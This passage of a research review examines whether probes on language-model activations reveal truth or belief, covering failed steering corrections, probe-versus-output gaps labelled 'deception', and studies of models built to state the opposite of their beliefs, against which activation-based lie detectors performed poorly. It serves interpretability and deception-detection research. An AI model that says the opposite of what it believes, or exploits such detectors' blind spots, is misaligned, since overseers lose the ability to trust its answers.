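Roy and colleagues offer two explanations for the failed corrections. The direction may only correlate with errors, or a shift at one layer and one token may be too crude to correct them. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

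A third possibility is that the probe predicts when an answer will be wrong without detecting that a statement is false. For example, it might read a feature that represents the question as unfamiliar. A shift that made the question seem familiar wouldn't supply the missing fact, so it wouldn't correct the answer, even if the model used this feature for something else, such as controlling when it expresses doubt.

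A correction rate of exactly 0% is also surprising. The rate stayed there even when the researchers sampled answers with some randomness, which alone would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones. They report no check that the shift changed the answers at all, so the intervention may have failed for technical reasons.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) included such a check. Its author confirmed that stronger shifts had larger effects on the output, then tried seven ways to choose a direction. The outputs changed, but none of the methods consistently raised the success rate.

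*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports similar failures on medical questions. It estimates that 88% of the signal separating the two groups of examples was shared with computation the task needs, which may explain the failures. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the model was using some of the erased information. A failure to correct answers by steering along a direction therefore doesn't show that the model ignores that direction.

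*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studied associations stated in the prompt, such as which item goes with which. Steering guided by a probe corrected some of the models' mistakes, and its benefit grew during training. The prompt in this task contains the right answer, so steering can move the model towards information it already has. That fits the third explanation for Roy and colleagues' result, though the tasks and methods differ in other ways.

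### When the probe is right and the output is wrong

If a probe answers 75% of questions correctly and the model's output only 70%, the model did not necessarily know the answer to the other 5% and say something else. Li and colleagues reported a gap of 40 points between probe and output on TruthfulQA. Their probe only had to judge proposed answers, where guessing gives about 50%, while the model had to produce its own answers, so much of the gap could come from the difference in tasks.

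In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with model outputs on the same two-answer questions. They used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets: BoolQ, science exam questions (SciQ), and true and false factual claims (CREAK). They divided the disagreements into three main categories, which the table illustrates with invented probabilities for the correct answer.

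| Category | Output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| "Deception": the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Heterogeneity: each does better on different questions | 0.95 on some, 0.50 on others | 0.50 on the first, 0.95 on the others |

Only the second category fits the idea that the model knew the answer and said something else. Liu and colleagues use the word "deception" as a label and don't claim that the models intended to deceive. These were the accuracies for GPT-J:

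| Dataset | Output | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the output rarely contradicted each other confidently. When only one of them was right, it was the output nearly as often as the probe. Averaging the two helped on SciQ, so the output contained information that the probe had missed.

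Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, along with many errors by the probe, but GPT-J's output on CREAK was no better than guessing. A model that confidently answered "true" to everything would produce the same pattern, because every false claim the probe confidently detected would count as "deception". Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per experiment and expect better prompts to change the results, especially on CREAK.

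They attribute the probes' advantage largely to better calibration but don't estimate how much of it calibration explains. When a calibrated predictor gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while GPT-J's outputs were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

A classifier can be more accurate than a model's own answers without revealing hidden knowledge. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for every true statement and 0.7 for every false one. It always answers "true", so it gets half of a balanced dataset right. A classifier trained on labels can learn to set the threshold at 0.8 and get every statement right, using only information that the model's output probabilities already contain.

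The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Casper (2023) said in a talk that unpublished experiments with a contrast-consistency objective gave similar results. Fine-tuning may teach a model new facts as well as how to answer, but training a probe on labels carries a similar risk.

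Looking only at questions the model got wrong creates another problem, because if the questions have yes or no answers, the correct answer is always the opposite of the model's output. A probe trained on these errors could reach 100% accuracy by reading the output and reversing it. Ravulapalli and Chadha also give an information-theoretic counterexample showing that decoding correct answers on errors alone can't establish that the output discarded information.

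To show that a model knew an answer, we need evidence that doesn't come from the probe. The quirky models provide some, since they answer correctly when the prompt contains the other name. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a looser criterion, counting a "knowledge-available error" when a model's most likely answer is wrong but at least one sampled answer is right. With five samples, a model that guesses correctly 20% of the time would give at least one right answer on 67% of questions. Correct answers to several differently worded questions would be better evidence.

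### Four claims about truth

A claim that a probe has found truth in a model can mean four things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Truth can be decoded | High accuracy on new statements, compared with random directions and with the model's output probabilities |
| The model represents truth | The same feature tracks truth across subjects where it differs from wording, probability and common belief, and the feature can be mistaken |
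| The model uses this representation | Shifting it changes answers and decisions as a change in belief would, while random shifts of the same size don't |
| The model believes what the probe reads | The readings match the model's behaviour across many questions and decisions, including where the model is wrong |

One of Jacqueline Harding's (2023) criteria for representation, which Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, is that a representation can be mistaken. Suppose a model places a river in the wrong country whenever it is asked, and plans journeys based on that location. A probe for belief should then score the false location as true, although an ordinary accuracy test would count this as an error.

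Testing whether a probe reads a model's belief requires models whose beliefs researchers have established without the probe. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 reasoning models that say the opposite of what they believe, and verified their beliefs from their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

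Behaviour can also provide evidence of belief without any probe. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that it would go far, because a language model's behaviour is limited and researchers can't pay it for accurate bets. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that it goes further than this suggests. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions. They then tested whether a single number z, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers. For decisions with stated stakes, one version of their model is

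logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(z) = log(z/(1 − z)), and τ is the probability above which acting is worthwhile. If a missed case is twice as costly as a false alarm, τ is 1/3. With α = 0 and β = 3, a model with z = 0.5 would act 89% of the time and one with z = 0.25 would act 23% of the time.

For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of their answers ranked the rest correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable. If a system has beliefs when attributing them predicts its behaviour well, this is direct evidence that capable models have beliefs about such cases.

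It doesn't show where in the activations these beliefs are, or whether they belong to the model or to a persona. Smolin and Wilder also found that the beliefs changed as a model reasoned, so they may belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. If a probe reads the same beliefs, its score should predict z even when z is far from the truth, and shifting the activations along the probe's direction should change all 16 answers as a change in z would.
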